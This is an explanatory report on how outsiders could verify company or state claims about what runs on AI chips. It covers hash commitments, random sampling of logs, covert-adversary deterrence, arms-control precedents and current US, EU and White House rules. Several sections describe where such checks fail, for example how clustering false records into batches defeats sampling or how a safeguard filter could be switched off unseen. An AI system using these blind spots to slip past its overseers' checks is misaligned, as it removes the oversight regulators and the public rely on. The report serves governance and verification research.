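# Verifying Compliance Claims About Deployed AI Workloads

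## Claims about AI workloads and who checks them

Verification of AI workloads means checking what a company or a state says about the computations on its AI chips. A workload is a set of these computations, such as answering a chatbot's users or training a new model. The claims concern which model answers users, which safeguards are active and whether the chips are doing anything else. Companies make such claims to customers and regulators, and governments may come to make them to one another under treaties. Outsiders can see very little of what the claims describe. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that even a paying customer of a cloud service has no guarantee that an answer came from the intended model.

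A company might state that, on a given day, model M served every user of one of its products, M had passed safety test T, safeguard S (a filter that refuses dangerous requests) was on, and nothing else ran on the cluster of chips behind the product. An auditor has to separate the claims in this statement. Showing that M produced answers does not show that it produced them for every user, since the company could have sent some users to a cheaper model. The test result matters only if the tested model is the one in service. The safeguard had to run all day and on all the traffic. The claim that nothing else ran is about an absence, and even complete knowledge of M would not help the auditor determine whether it is true.

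### How a deployed model runs

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training is the long computation that sets the weights, fine-tuning adjusts them afterwards to shape the model's behaviour, and inference is the use of the finished model to do work. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a reply, the chips run the text so far through all the model's layers to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Engineers call this calculation a forward pass. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass, so a reply of five hundred tokens takes roughly five hundred passes.

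The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications in parallel. One user's request would leave most of that capacity idle, so the serving software groups requests from many users into a batch, and each pass adds one token to every reply in the batch. An auditor who wants to reproduce a calculation exactly needs to know how many requests shared the pass, because batch size can affect the order in which the chips add numbers, and that order affects rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the same request could yield slightly different numbers in a batch of another size.

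AI chips sit on circuit boards inside servers, servers stand in racks, and a cluster is a set of racks joined by a network. The data centre is the building, with its power and cooling, and may hold several clusters. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so their weights are spread over several, and the chips must exchange intermediate results during every pass. This requires a very fast network. NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* gives 130 terabytes per second for the links among the GPUs of a single rack. That is about ten thousand times the capacity of a typical connection to the outside world, which carries 100 gigabits per second according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

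This makes the boundary of the data centre a good place to monitor, and Cankaya and colleagues trace a user's request across it. The encrypted request arrives from the internet through a large router at the edge of the site. A gateway just inside decrypts it, and the internal network carries it to a server. The reply leaves by the same route, often one token at a time, with about 200 bytes of formatting around each token. A network tap, which is a recording device on the cable, could capture everything that crosses.

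### Provers, verifiers and commitments

Researchers call the party that runs the chips and makes the claims the prover, and the party that checks them the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) allows the prover to be a company or a government, and the verifier to be a government body or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with multilateral agreements, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. There may also be several parties on the prover's side. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the developer who trains a model is not in general the deployer who serves it to users. If the company in the example licenses M from a developer and rents its cluster from a cloud provider, its statement rests partly on what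 those two have told it.

The practice of checking claims about AI workloads is new. *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the outside evaluators METR, Apollo and SecureBio among those now working with leading developers. It adds that outside evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of how developers build their models. Evaluators test the model the developer gives them access to, which may not be the model in service a month later. The workshop, which brought together over 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026, gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. Participants thought this was feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

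How strong the proof must be depends on who is checking the claim. A customer mostly wants to know that the vendor has not skimped on the service. A rival state must plan for a covert adversary, a prover that complies only where it is likely to be caught cheating, and this prover has a government's resources. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that fifteen rely on commercial technology already in production. Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

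Checking begins when the prover reports computation, which is then called a declared workload. Any other computation on the chips is undeclared. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, the declarations would include model weights, training code and usage data, which cover nearly everything a company would most want to keep secret. With cryptography, the prover can commit to this material without disclosing it.

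The tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how a prover can commit to data by sending only its hash. The prover later reveals the data, either to the verifier or inside a secure facility that both sides trust, and hashing it again shows whether it matches the commitment. In the example, the company would commit to the weights of M and, as the day went on, to a log of requests and answers. If it later swapped in different weights or altered an answer, the hashes would no longer match.

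The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of opening the whole log. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the verifier picks *k* of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 picks are enough to detect misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96% confidence, however large the total traffic. This assumes that the verifier can tell whether a record is false after opening it, because a commitment fixes what the prover said but is not evidence that it was true. Sampling also cannot detect requests that the company left out of the log.

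### The four subgoals

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors have long checked separately whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues started from this division and refined it into four subgoals for AI.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | Part of the company's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared work happened as stated | M produced the answers in the log, with S running |
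| 1B | Declared models, data and code have the required properties | M passes T; S refuses what it should |
| 2A | Known clusters did no undeclared work | Nothing else ran on the cluster |
| 2B | No hidden clusters exist | None |

If all four hold, compliance follows, because everything declared is within the rules and there is nothing else. Some claims in the example span more than one cell of the table. A safeguard can run on every request and still be useless, so S needs both 1A and 1B. The claim that M served every user involves three cells. For users in the log, it falls under 1A. If the company answered some users with another model on the same cluster and kept them out of the log, only a check for undeclared work (2A) would find them. If it answered them from a cluster that it never mentioned, finding them falls under 2B.

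A verifier can achieve one subgoal without achieving another, as 1A and 2A illustrate. The 2026 paper *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines what a verifier can learn about hidden computation from a trusted electricity meter. It has to assume that the declared computation really ran, because a meter alone cannot confirm that. Conversely, a verifier might reproduce every logged answer exactly and learn nothing about what the chips did in between.

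Claims of absence are generally harder to verify. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can show it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may have to produce a lot of varied evidence to show it lacks one. 2A is more tractable than most such claims because the number of chips is finite. Suppose the cluster in the example has 10,000 chips, which provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the verifier can account for 228,000 of those, at most 12,000 remain for anything undeclared, the equivalent of 500 chips running all day.

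Whether such a remainder is tolerable depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues limit their framework to large-scale use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and warn that small deployments could fall within the error margins of some methods. The company's claim that "nothing else ran", read literally and for a single day, is therefore much stricter than 2A as they define it. An auditor would want to agree on a threshold before starting.

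That leaves 2B, the one subgoal that no audit of a known site can settle. Inspectors can look for an unreported cluster in the next hall, which Baker and colleagues count as part of 2B, but however thorough they are, they cannot tell from one building whether there is another elsewhere. The company's statement makes no claim about other sites. A reader could easily conclude that the company ran no untested model anywhere that day, but the statement would not support this even if every word were proved. Evidence on hidden sites has to come from outside. The research group Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits to follow the construction of large facilities, as its *AI data centers* pages describe, though these are mostly facilities that nobody is trying to conceal. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer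 tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret buildings, partly because many small sites may soon be able to train a model together.

Not every agreement needs all four subgoals. According to Baker and colleagues, a rule that a company must run the model it advertises, rather than a cheaper one, requires only 1A. A cap on how much computing power an actor may own requires only 2B, because the cap does not depend on how the chips are used. Where a rule requires several subgoals, the least secure one determines the overall chance of detection, because a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. If a regime would catch 99% of violations at declared sites but only 20% of hidden clusters, its chance of catching such a prover is close to 20%. Baker and colleagues note that this estimate ignores the possibility that a prover might spread a violation thinly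 over several subgoals.

### Origins and constraints

Besides the distinction between correct and complete, arms control gave the field a model for inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the IAEA combines accounts of declared nuclear material with on-site inspection, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery, and notes how often writers on AI take the agency as a model. The idea of applying such methods to chips comes from compute governance, a line of policy research that treats computing hardware as the most governable ingredient of AI because inspectors can count chips, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Harack and colleagues credit Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for catching rule-breaking in large training runs as the main inspiration for much of their work. Cryptography supplied commitments and the terms "prover"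 and "verifier", which Baker and colleagues trace to a 1985 paper on interactive proofs by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff.

Two broad surveys appeared before or alongside the framework of Baker and colleagues. In one, Scher and Thiergart aim to show how governments, such as those of the United States and China, could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development. They consider three policy goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that model evaluation results are authentic. Most of the technical methods they review need years of development, but they argue that physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often substitute for missing technology. They also note that many of the mechanisms would be useful for domestic regulation.

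Harack and colleagues ask which kinds of international agreement states could verify. They deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that developers can train large models across distant sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. They still conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, though not today. They are far less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

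Harack and colleagues say that states negotiating such agreements must mainly decide how much certainty they need, and how much money, security or computing speed each party will give up, and how much delay it will accept, to get a little more. In the audit of a running model, this means weighing the strength of the proof against the lost performance and the secrets exposed. The company in the example could let the verifier copy M and rerun the whole day's traffic. That would be strong evidence about the declared work, but it would take a great deal of extra computation and require handing over M. The company could instead keep the weights to itself and attach a full cryptographic proof to each answer, but Anchuri and colleagues say existing systems need hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. An electricity meter on the building would slow nothing down and reveal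 little, but it would give only a rough, noisy picture of what the chips were doing. FAR.AI's account of the workshop lists this coarseness as a possible advantage between states that fear for their commercial secrets.

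## What makes a compliance claim credible

Suppose the company in the example truthfully says that M served every user, S was on all day and nothing else ran. A regulator or a rival still has no reason to believe it. For an auditor's purposes, credibility depends very little on the character of whoever makes the claim. A claim is credible when the checks around it would probably catch a party with reason to lie, early enough for others to respond.

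A claim can be true without being credible, as when an honest company has kept no records. Publishing a million log entries adds little credibility if outsiders cannot tell genuine entries from invented ones. A company could reveal almost nothing, sending the verifier a hash every hour and opening a few records inside a secure facility, and still run a serious risk of being caught if it lied. Credibility also does not establish safety, since an auditor may be certain which model ran even if that model is dangerous.

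Harack and colleagues identify three purposes for verification: to detect violations so that others can act on them, to deter violations by making detection likely, and to let compliant parties demonstrate their compliance. The third purpose gives honest companies a reason to want checks, since customers and regulators cannot otherwise tell them apart from dishonest ones.

### Honest, covert and malicious adversaries

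How strict the checks must be depends on what the verifier assumes about the prover. Cryptographers faced the same problem in secure multiparty computation, where several parties calculate a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without showing one another their private inputs. They traditionally assumed either a semi-honest adversary, which follows every instruction but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, or a malicious adversary, which may do anything. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, observed that protocols designed for semi-honest adversaries were efficient but gave weak protection, while those designed for malicious adversaries gave strong protection but were usually too slow to use.

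Aumann and Lindell proposed the covert adversary as a middle case between adversaries who follow the protocol and those who cheat whether or not they will be caught. A covert adversary is willing to break any rule but wants to avoid getting caught. They thought this described business, politics and diplomacy fairly well, because exposure there brings embarrassment and damages reputations.

All three types of adversary can appear in an audit of AI chips. The semi-honest adversary is often the inspector, who runs each test as agreed but tries to learn the secrets of M. A covert company would serve some users a cheaper model if it thought nobody would notice. A malicious state might break an agreement even if detection were certain, perhaps because it already planned to leave. Checks will not deter such a state, but they can still warn everyone else.

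For the covert case, Aumann and Lindell define a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that an attempt to cheat is detected. In one of their protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the program that the two will run together. The other party picks all but one at random, has them opened, inspects them and uses the remaining copy. Someone who tampers with one copy out of ten escapes detection only if that copy stays closed, which happens one time in ten. A further safeguard on the inputs brings the factor to about 0.9 with ten copies. A version with three copies takes less computation but has a factor of one half. In both versions, a party can still cheat and, with luck, escape detection entirely.

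Detecting cheating is also different from proving it to others. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) notes that the original covert protocols gave the victim no way to show a third party who had cheated. In later protocols, described in *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), the honest party can produce a certificate of the cheating that anyone can check and that reveals none of the honest party's private data. An AI audit needs something similar whenever a court, or the other members of a treaty, must decide how to respond. Signed commitments provide part of this. If the company signed the hash of a record, it cannot later disown the record, but a judge who wants to confirm that M would have given a different answer still needs access to M.

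### What random checks can find

The sampling formula introduced earlier, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives the chance of picking at least one false record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, each random pick is genuine with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent picks are all genuine with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand and 3,200 picks, the chance of missing every false record is about 4%, so the chance of detection is about 96%. Cankaya estimates that recomputing such a sample can take as little as a hundred-thousandth of the computing a large service uses for its daily traffic.

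| Share of records that are false | Chance of detection, 3,200 checks | Chance of detection, 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The bottom row shows the limit of sampling. Sampling is good at catching a prover that misreports a percentage of its work, such as a company that sends one user in a thousand to a cheaper model. But if only one of the company's ten million answers in a day broke the rules, 3,200 checks would almost certainly miss it, and the verifier would have to open 9.5 million records for a 95% chance of finding it. That one answer might be the instructions for a weapon, so rules against rare and grave acts need another kind of check, such as a screen that uses little compute and runs on every record.

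The arithmetic also depends on how the verifier draws the sample. The prover must commit to its records before it knows or can predict which ones the verifier will open. Otherwise it could make sure those records were genuine. The picks must also be independent. Cankaya gets 3,200 records by taking 50 batches of 64 requests each. If false records were scattered evenly, this would work as well as 3,200 separate picks. If they filled whole batches, one batch in a thousand, the verifier would in effect have made only 50 picks, and the chance of detection would fall from 96% to about 5%. Drawing each record from a different batch avoids this.

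The calculation so far assumes that the check detects every false record it examines. If it detects only a fraction *s* of them, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − *sp*)^*k*. A check that misses half the false records has an 80% chance of catching the company in 3,200 picks, and the verifier needs 6,400 picks to get back to 96%.

False alarms do more damage. If the check wrongly flags one genuine record in a thousand, an honest company can expect about three false alarms in an audit of 3,200 checks, and has a 96% chance of at least one. With daily audits, it can expect more than a thousand a year. A company that falsified one record in a thousand would produce about six alarms per audit, half of them real. Because both counts vary by chance, the two companies are hard to tell apart. If the verifier acted only on seven or more alarms, it would accuse the honest company in between 4%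 and 5% of audits and catch the dishonest one in only 46%.

Retesting each flagged record would help if the errors were random. But if they had a lasting cause, such as a difference in rounding between the company's chips and the auditor's, the same genuine record would fail every time. Much of the appeal of bit-exact recomputation is that it should avoid this problem, because a genuine record should match in every digit. Where doubt remains, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier escalate gradually: ask for clarification, investigate the case, demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, ask for a temporary pause of the cluster, or impose a partial penalty.

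### When the risk of detection deters

Whether a 96% chance of detection is enough depends on what the prover stands to win and lose. Let *P* be the chance of detection, *L* the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating, and assume that a prover loses the gain if it is caught. Cheating then brings *G* with probability 1 − *P* and costs *L* with probability *P*. It is a bad bet on average when

*P* × *L* > (1 − *P*) × *G*.

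If a company could save $2 million by serving a cheaper model but would lose $20 million in fines and contracts if caught, any chance of detection above 9% would make cheating unprofitable, so even a modest audit would deter it. (The next section discusses the laws that determine actual penalties.) A state that expects a lasting military lead may value it at fifty times the cost of the sanctions it would face, so deterring it would require a chance of detection above 98%. A 96% chance of detection deters only provers whose gain is less than 24 times the penalty.

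Deterrence depends heavily on whether a caught cheat loses the gain. Aumann and Lindell remark that a bank robber who may keep the money after being caught has less to deter him. A regulator can make a company pay back what it saved, but a state that has trained a forbidden model will probably still have the weights after inspectors report it. The chance of detection times the penalty must then exceed the gain (*P* × *L* > *G*), so if the gain is larger than the penalty, no chance of detection is high enough. To deter such a state, the parties must either raise the penalty or catch the violation before the state obtains the gain.

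The prover's own estimates are the figures that matter. A secret detection method may catch a cheat, but it can't deter anyone who doesn't suspect it exists. Concealment also has drawbacks, as Woolf (2011) points out in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress. A country that hides forbidden weapons may have to build or alter facilities to do so, and may end up less confident that the weapons are militarily useful.

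The size of the penalty depends on the other parties' willingness to impose it. Woolf recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s many American analysts expected the United States to do nothing about Soviet violations even if it detected them, for lack of military means or political will. They concluded that the treaties were a bad deal however good the monitoring was. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the critics' case in *The Verification Issue*, arguing that Soviet violations had not been deterred and often mattered militarily, with the SS-25 missile as a leading example. Whether or not the critics were right about that record, they were right that better monitoring changes nothing if *L* is close to zero.

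### Detection in time

American officials spent two decades arguing about how good detection had to be. According to Woolf, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if the United States could, with high confidence, detect a militarily significant violation in time to offset the threat. The Reagan administration considered this too lax because it believed that the Soviet Union broke provisions even when doing so brought no military advantage, and that tolerating such breaches was politically damaging. Its standard of "effective verification" also covered lesser violations that might call for a political response.

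In practice the two standards were much alike. When the negotiator Paul Nitze defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before the Senate, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States seeing some sign of it. Allan Krass sided with the older standard in a study he wrote at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He concluded from almost forty years of arms control that a system that treats every possible violation as equally important cannot survive the political tensions it makes worse. According to the study's foreword, people who argue over verification are often really arguing over whether to have arms control in the first place.

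In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call for "early and reliable warning signs", where "early" means before a nation has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage. This applies the older arms-control standard to computing instead of missiles, and it requires the parties to agree on what counts as significant. A month of forbidden training on ten thousand chips might count as significant when an hour of it would not.

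Timing depends on the delays between four moments that Harack and colleagues distinguish: when the prover carries out the rule, when it commits to a record of what it did, when the verifier can check that record, and when others enforce. The verifier generally wants these close together, but the prover may want them further apart, because records that stay locked away for some months reveal less. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 90 days. If the prover commits daily, the verifier checks weekly and a dispute takes three weeks to settle, the other parties can respond after about a month, with two thirds of the run still to go. If the verifier opens the records only after six months, the evidence may be just as strong, but the model will already have been trained.

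Sampling also delays detection. If an auditor checks 3,200 records a day, a prover that falsifies one record in ten thousand has a 27% chance of being caught on the first day and a 96% chance of being caught within ten days. Such an audit therefore works reasonably well against a practice that lasts for months, but poorly against something a prover needs to do only once.

Detecting breaches quickly also makes cooperation easier to sustain. Harack and colleagues compare an agreement to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best if only it cheats, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Restraint can last if each side expects the other to answer a breach by withdrawing cooperation. The sooner a breach comes to light, the less the cheater gains before the other side responds, so even fairly impatient parties may find it worth complying.

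### Whether checking workloads is a prerequisite

Cankaya calls the verification of claims about AI workloads "a prerequisite for credible AI governance of covert adversaries". The argument behind this has four premises:

1. Important rules on AI concern what runs on the chips.
2. Some of the parties bound by those rules are covert adversaries.
3. Such parties will keep the rules only if others can detect violations in time and respond.
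4. Only checks on the workloads themselves can detect violations of rules about workloads.

If all four are true, rules on AI without workload checks will not bind the parties that most need binding.

The claim that important rules concern computation is reasonable if it is not taken to cover all of them. Baker and colleagues, for example, leave rules on companies' cybersecurity and ownership largely outside their framework. Whether a party is a covert adversary depends on the agreement. The 2002 Moscow Treaty, in which the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their deployed nuclear warheads, had no verification provisions. Woolf quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, as saying that neither side had an interest in evading a treaty that only wrote down reductions both had already announced. Agreements without verification have fared worse where parties were tempted to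 cheat. Baker and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks formal verification and that its violations are notorious.

The premise most open to doubt is that only workload checks can verify compliance, because insiders can also report violations. Wasil and colleagues cite the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three whistleblowers revealed, without any technical monitoring of the bank's computers, that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' funds. The bank settled for $415 million, and the informants received $83 million.

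The sampling formula gives a rough idea of when whistleblowing works. Baker and colleagues count 287 people listed as contributors to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If only ten people knew, it would be about 10%. Switching off a filter may require very few people, unlike training a large model in secret. The chances are also not really independent, since an employer can choose loyal people and watch them. Baker and colleagues add that automating AI research could reduce the number of potential informants, although data-centre staff and senior managers would probably remain.

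Several measures could make staff more likely to expose a false claim. Employees could see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, since they cannot recognize a lie without knowing what the company claimed. Regular in-person meetings between staff and the verifier would make it harder to stop an informant from reaching the verifier. Conflicting accounts in interviews might also expose people who do not want to talk. Questions would have to stay within an agreed scope to protect trade secrets, and a well-rehearsed group might still lie successfully.

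Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the prover's cooperation. Governments can watch for heat and construction from satellites, follow chip shipments through customs data, and look for unusual payments or electricity use. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. These methods are much better at finding a data centre than at revealing what it computes. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computations without cooperation. A spy or a hack might reveal those details, but a government may be unwilling to show such evidence to the allies whose help it needs in responding.

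Legal liability raises the penalty for a false claim but has little effect on the chance of detection. It can be powerful against a company, because a court can order the company to produce documents and can punish executives who sign false statements, but no court has comparable power over a rival state. A case also usually begins after someone has noticed a problem, and it may take years.

Cankaya's claim is too strong in general. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as separate layers of verification. They say each could in principle cover all four subgoals by itself, but that the effectiveness of each is unclear. For a domestic rule on large training runs, staff who can report safely and a regulator with legal powers might deter most companies. Cankaya's claim is much more persuasive when the party being verified is a rival state, or when a handful of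 trusted people could commit the violation on chips that are already running. Because so few people would need to be involved, Baker and colleagues doubt that evidence from personnel would be robust for small deployments.

In most cases the verifier would want evidence from both technical checks and staff. If a technical check has a 60% chance of catching a violation and the staff have an independent 50% chance, together they have an 80% chance. The gain may be larger, because tampering with the technical check usually requires accomplices, any of whom might talk.

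Even a rule that everyone verifiably obeys may fail to reduce the danger. Baker and colleagues give as examples a limit on the number of operations used to train a model and a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities. A verifier might confirm compliance with both beyond reasonable doubt, but it takes a separate analysis to show that models within the limits are safe enough. Whether they are safe enough also changes over time, because better algorithms and cheaper chips let developers do more with the same number of operations. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warned that, in arms control, governments that wrongly believe a treaty has reduced a threat are less likely to develop tools that would reduce it. Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit on computing to hold indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to monitor the most capable models, so that governments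 have time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

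## What current laws and accords ask auditors to check

No current law or accord requires an AI company to show an outsider what ran on its chips. The existing rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and mostly cover what these companies write about their models' risks. Some rules also require an outside auditor or let a regulator test a model. How much an audit helps someone who doubts the statement in the example depends on what the auditor examines.

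An auditor who reviews documents and procedures reads the company's safety policy, asks who approved the release of M and interviews the staff responsible for S. This can establish that the company requires S to be on at all times and has put someone in charge of it. An auditor who tests a model sends it dangerous requests and counts the refusals, which shows how the version the company supplied behaves on those requests. Evidence of what ran has to come from the service, for example from logs that the company committed to at the time or from a network tap. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether S was on at a given time. If an engineer switched S off for an hour to speed up replies, the policy would still be sound and M would still pass T. An auditor could then review the documents and test the model correctly and still endorse a false statement.

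### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes from the text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of control. Internal controls monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for breaking into computer systems. An internal team makes sure that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether they do. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

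The external auditor must assess whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". In the example, these could well include S. But the company decides what it intends S to do, and the wording that Webindia123 reports doesn't guarantee the auditor any particular access. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, with no stated duty to publish them or send them to the government.

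A false claim under the accord carries no direct legal penalty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, though The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that he did not specify who might sit on it.

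The accord came without dates, but the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before settling the standards that the controls must meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

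The auditors' task is also vague. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could mean anything from an annual review to a permanent connection to the company's logs.

The accord is at least public, unlike another voluntary framework described in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), which came out of a White House meeting with leading AI companies in August 2026. If a company says it complies with unpublished rules, outsiders cannot tell what it is claiming.

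### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and all three laws share the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and publish a report before deploying a new frontier model. These laws set a high threshold for catastrophic risk. For example, the definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

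Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. Their officials rely on what companies publish, on incident reports and on employees who come forward. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York will allow 72 hours when its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or about whether it is following its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the example, the ban would cover a lie about S if the company's framework relied on S to prevent catastrophic misuse. It would probably not cover a lie about which model answered users unless the substitute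 was dangerous. Consumer-protection law ordinarily covers selling a cheaper model under the name of a better one.

Illinois SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). By contrast, the Californian, New York and European rules generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risk management, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, mentions requirements on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

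The audit duty in Illinois's frontier AI Act begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These fines are small for the companies concerned, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer that must have an audit. Suppose the company in the example could save $2 million by running S on only part of its traffic, but would have to give up the saving if caught. Cheating would lose money on average only if the chance of detection was above 67% with a $1 million fine, or above 40% with a $3 million fine. Lost customers would add to the penalty, and a court might count several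 violations. Even so, deterring cheating through fines alone would require much better detection than a review of documents is likely to provide.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union relies more on its regulator's powers than on private auditors. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. One way developers can demonstrate compliance is by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories to its safety chapter write a risk framework, submit a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office and, in many cases, bring in external evaluators.

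The code is also broader than the American state laws. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, assessed how well both cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They judged that the code fully covers the first three and partly covers social harms, while SB 53 and RAISE fully cover only information security and leave out social harms.

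Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if these are not enough to assess compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through the model's API or by further technical means, including access to the source code. These enforcement powers apply from August 2026. A developer that supplies misleading information or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

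A company with €10 billion in sales could be fined up to €300 million. A 0.7% chance of being caught and fined that amount would outweigh a €2 million saving. This is a much stronger deterrent than the American laws provide, but the Commission would still have to discover that the information was false, and any logs it requested would be the company's own.

### Which parts of the company's statement the rules reach

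| Regime | Who checks | What they examine | Part of the statement within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor hired by the company | Procedures, perhaps with tests of a model | S works, if the company lets the auditor test it |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE | State officials, using companies' reports and tips from staff | Documents | The company reported how it tested M |
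| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Documents and procedures | The company followed its own rules for T and S |
| EU AI Act and code | The Commission, with experts it may appoint | Documents and tests of a model | M passes T; S refuses what it should under test |

The remaining claims are that M served every user, that S was on all day and that nothing else ran. Checking them requires evidence of what actually ran, which no regime in the table makes developers produce routinely.

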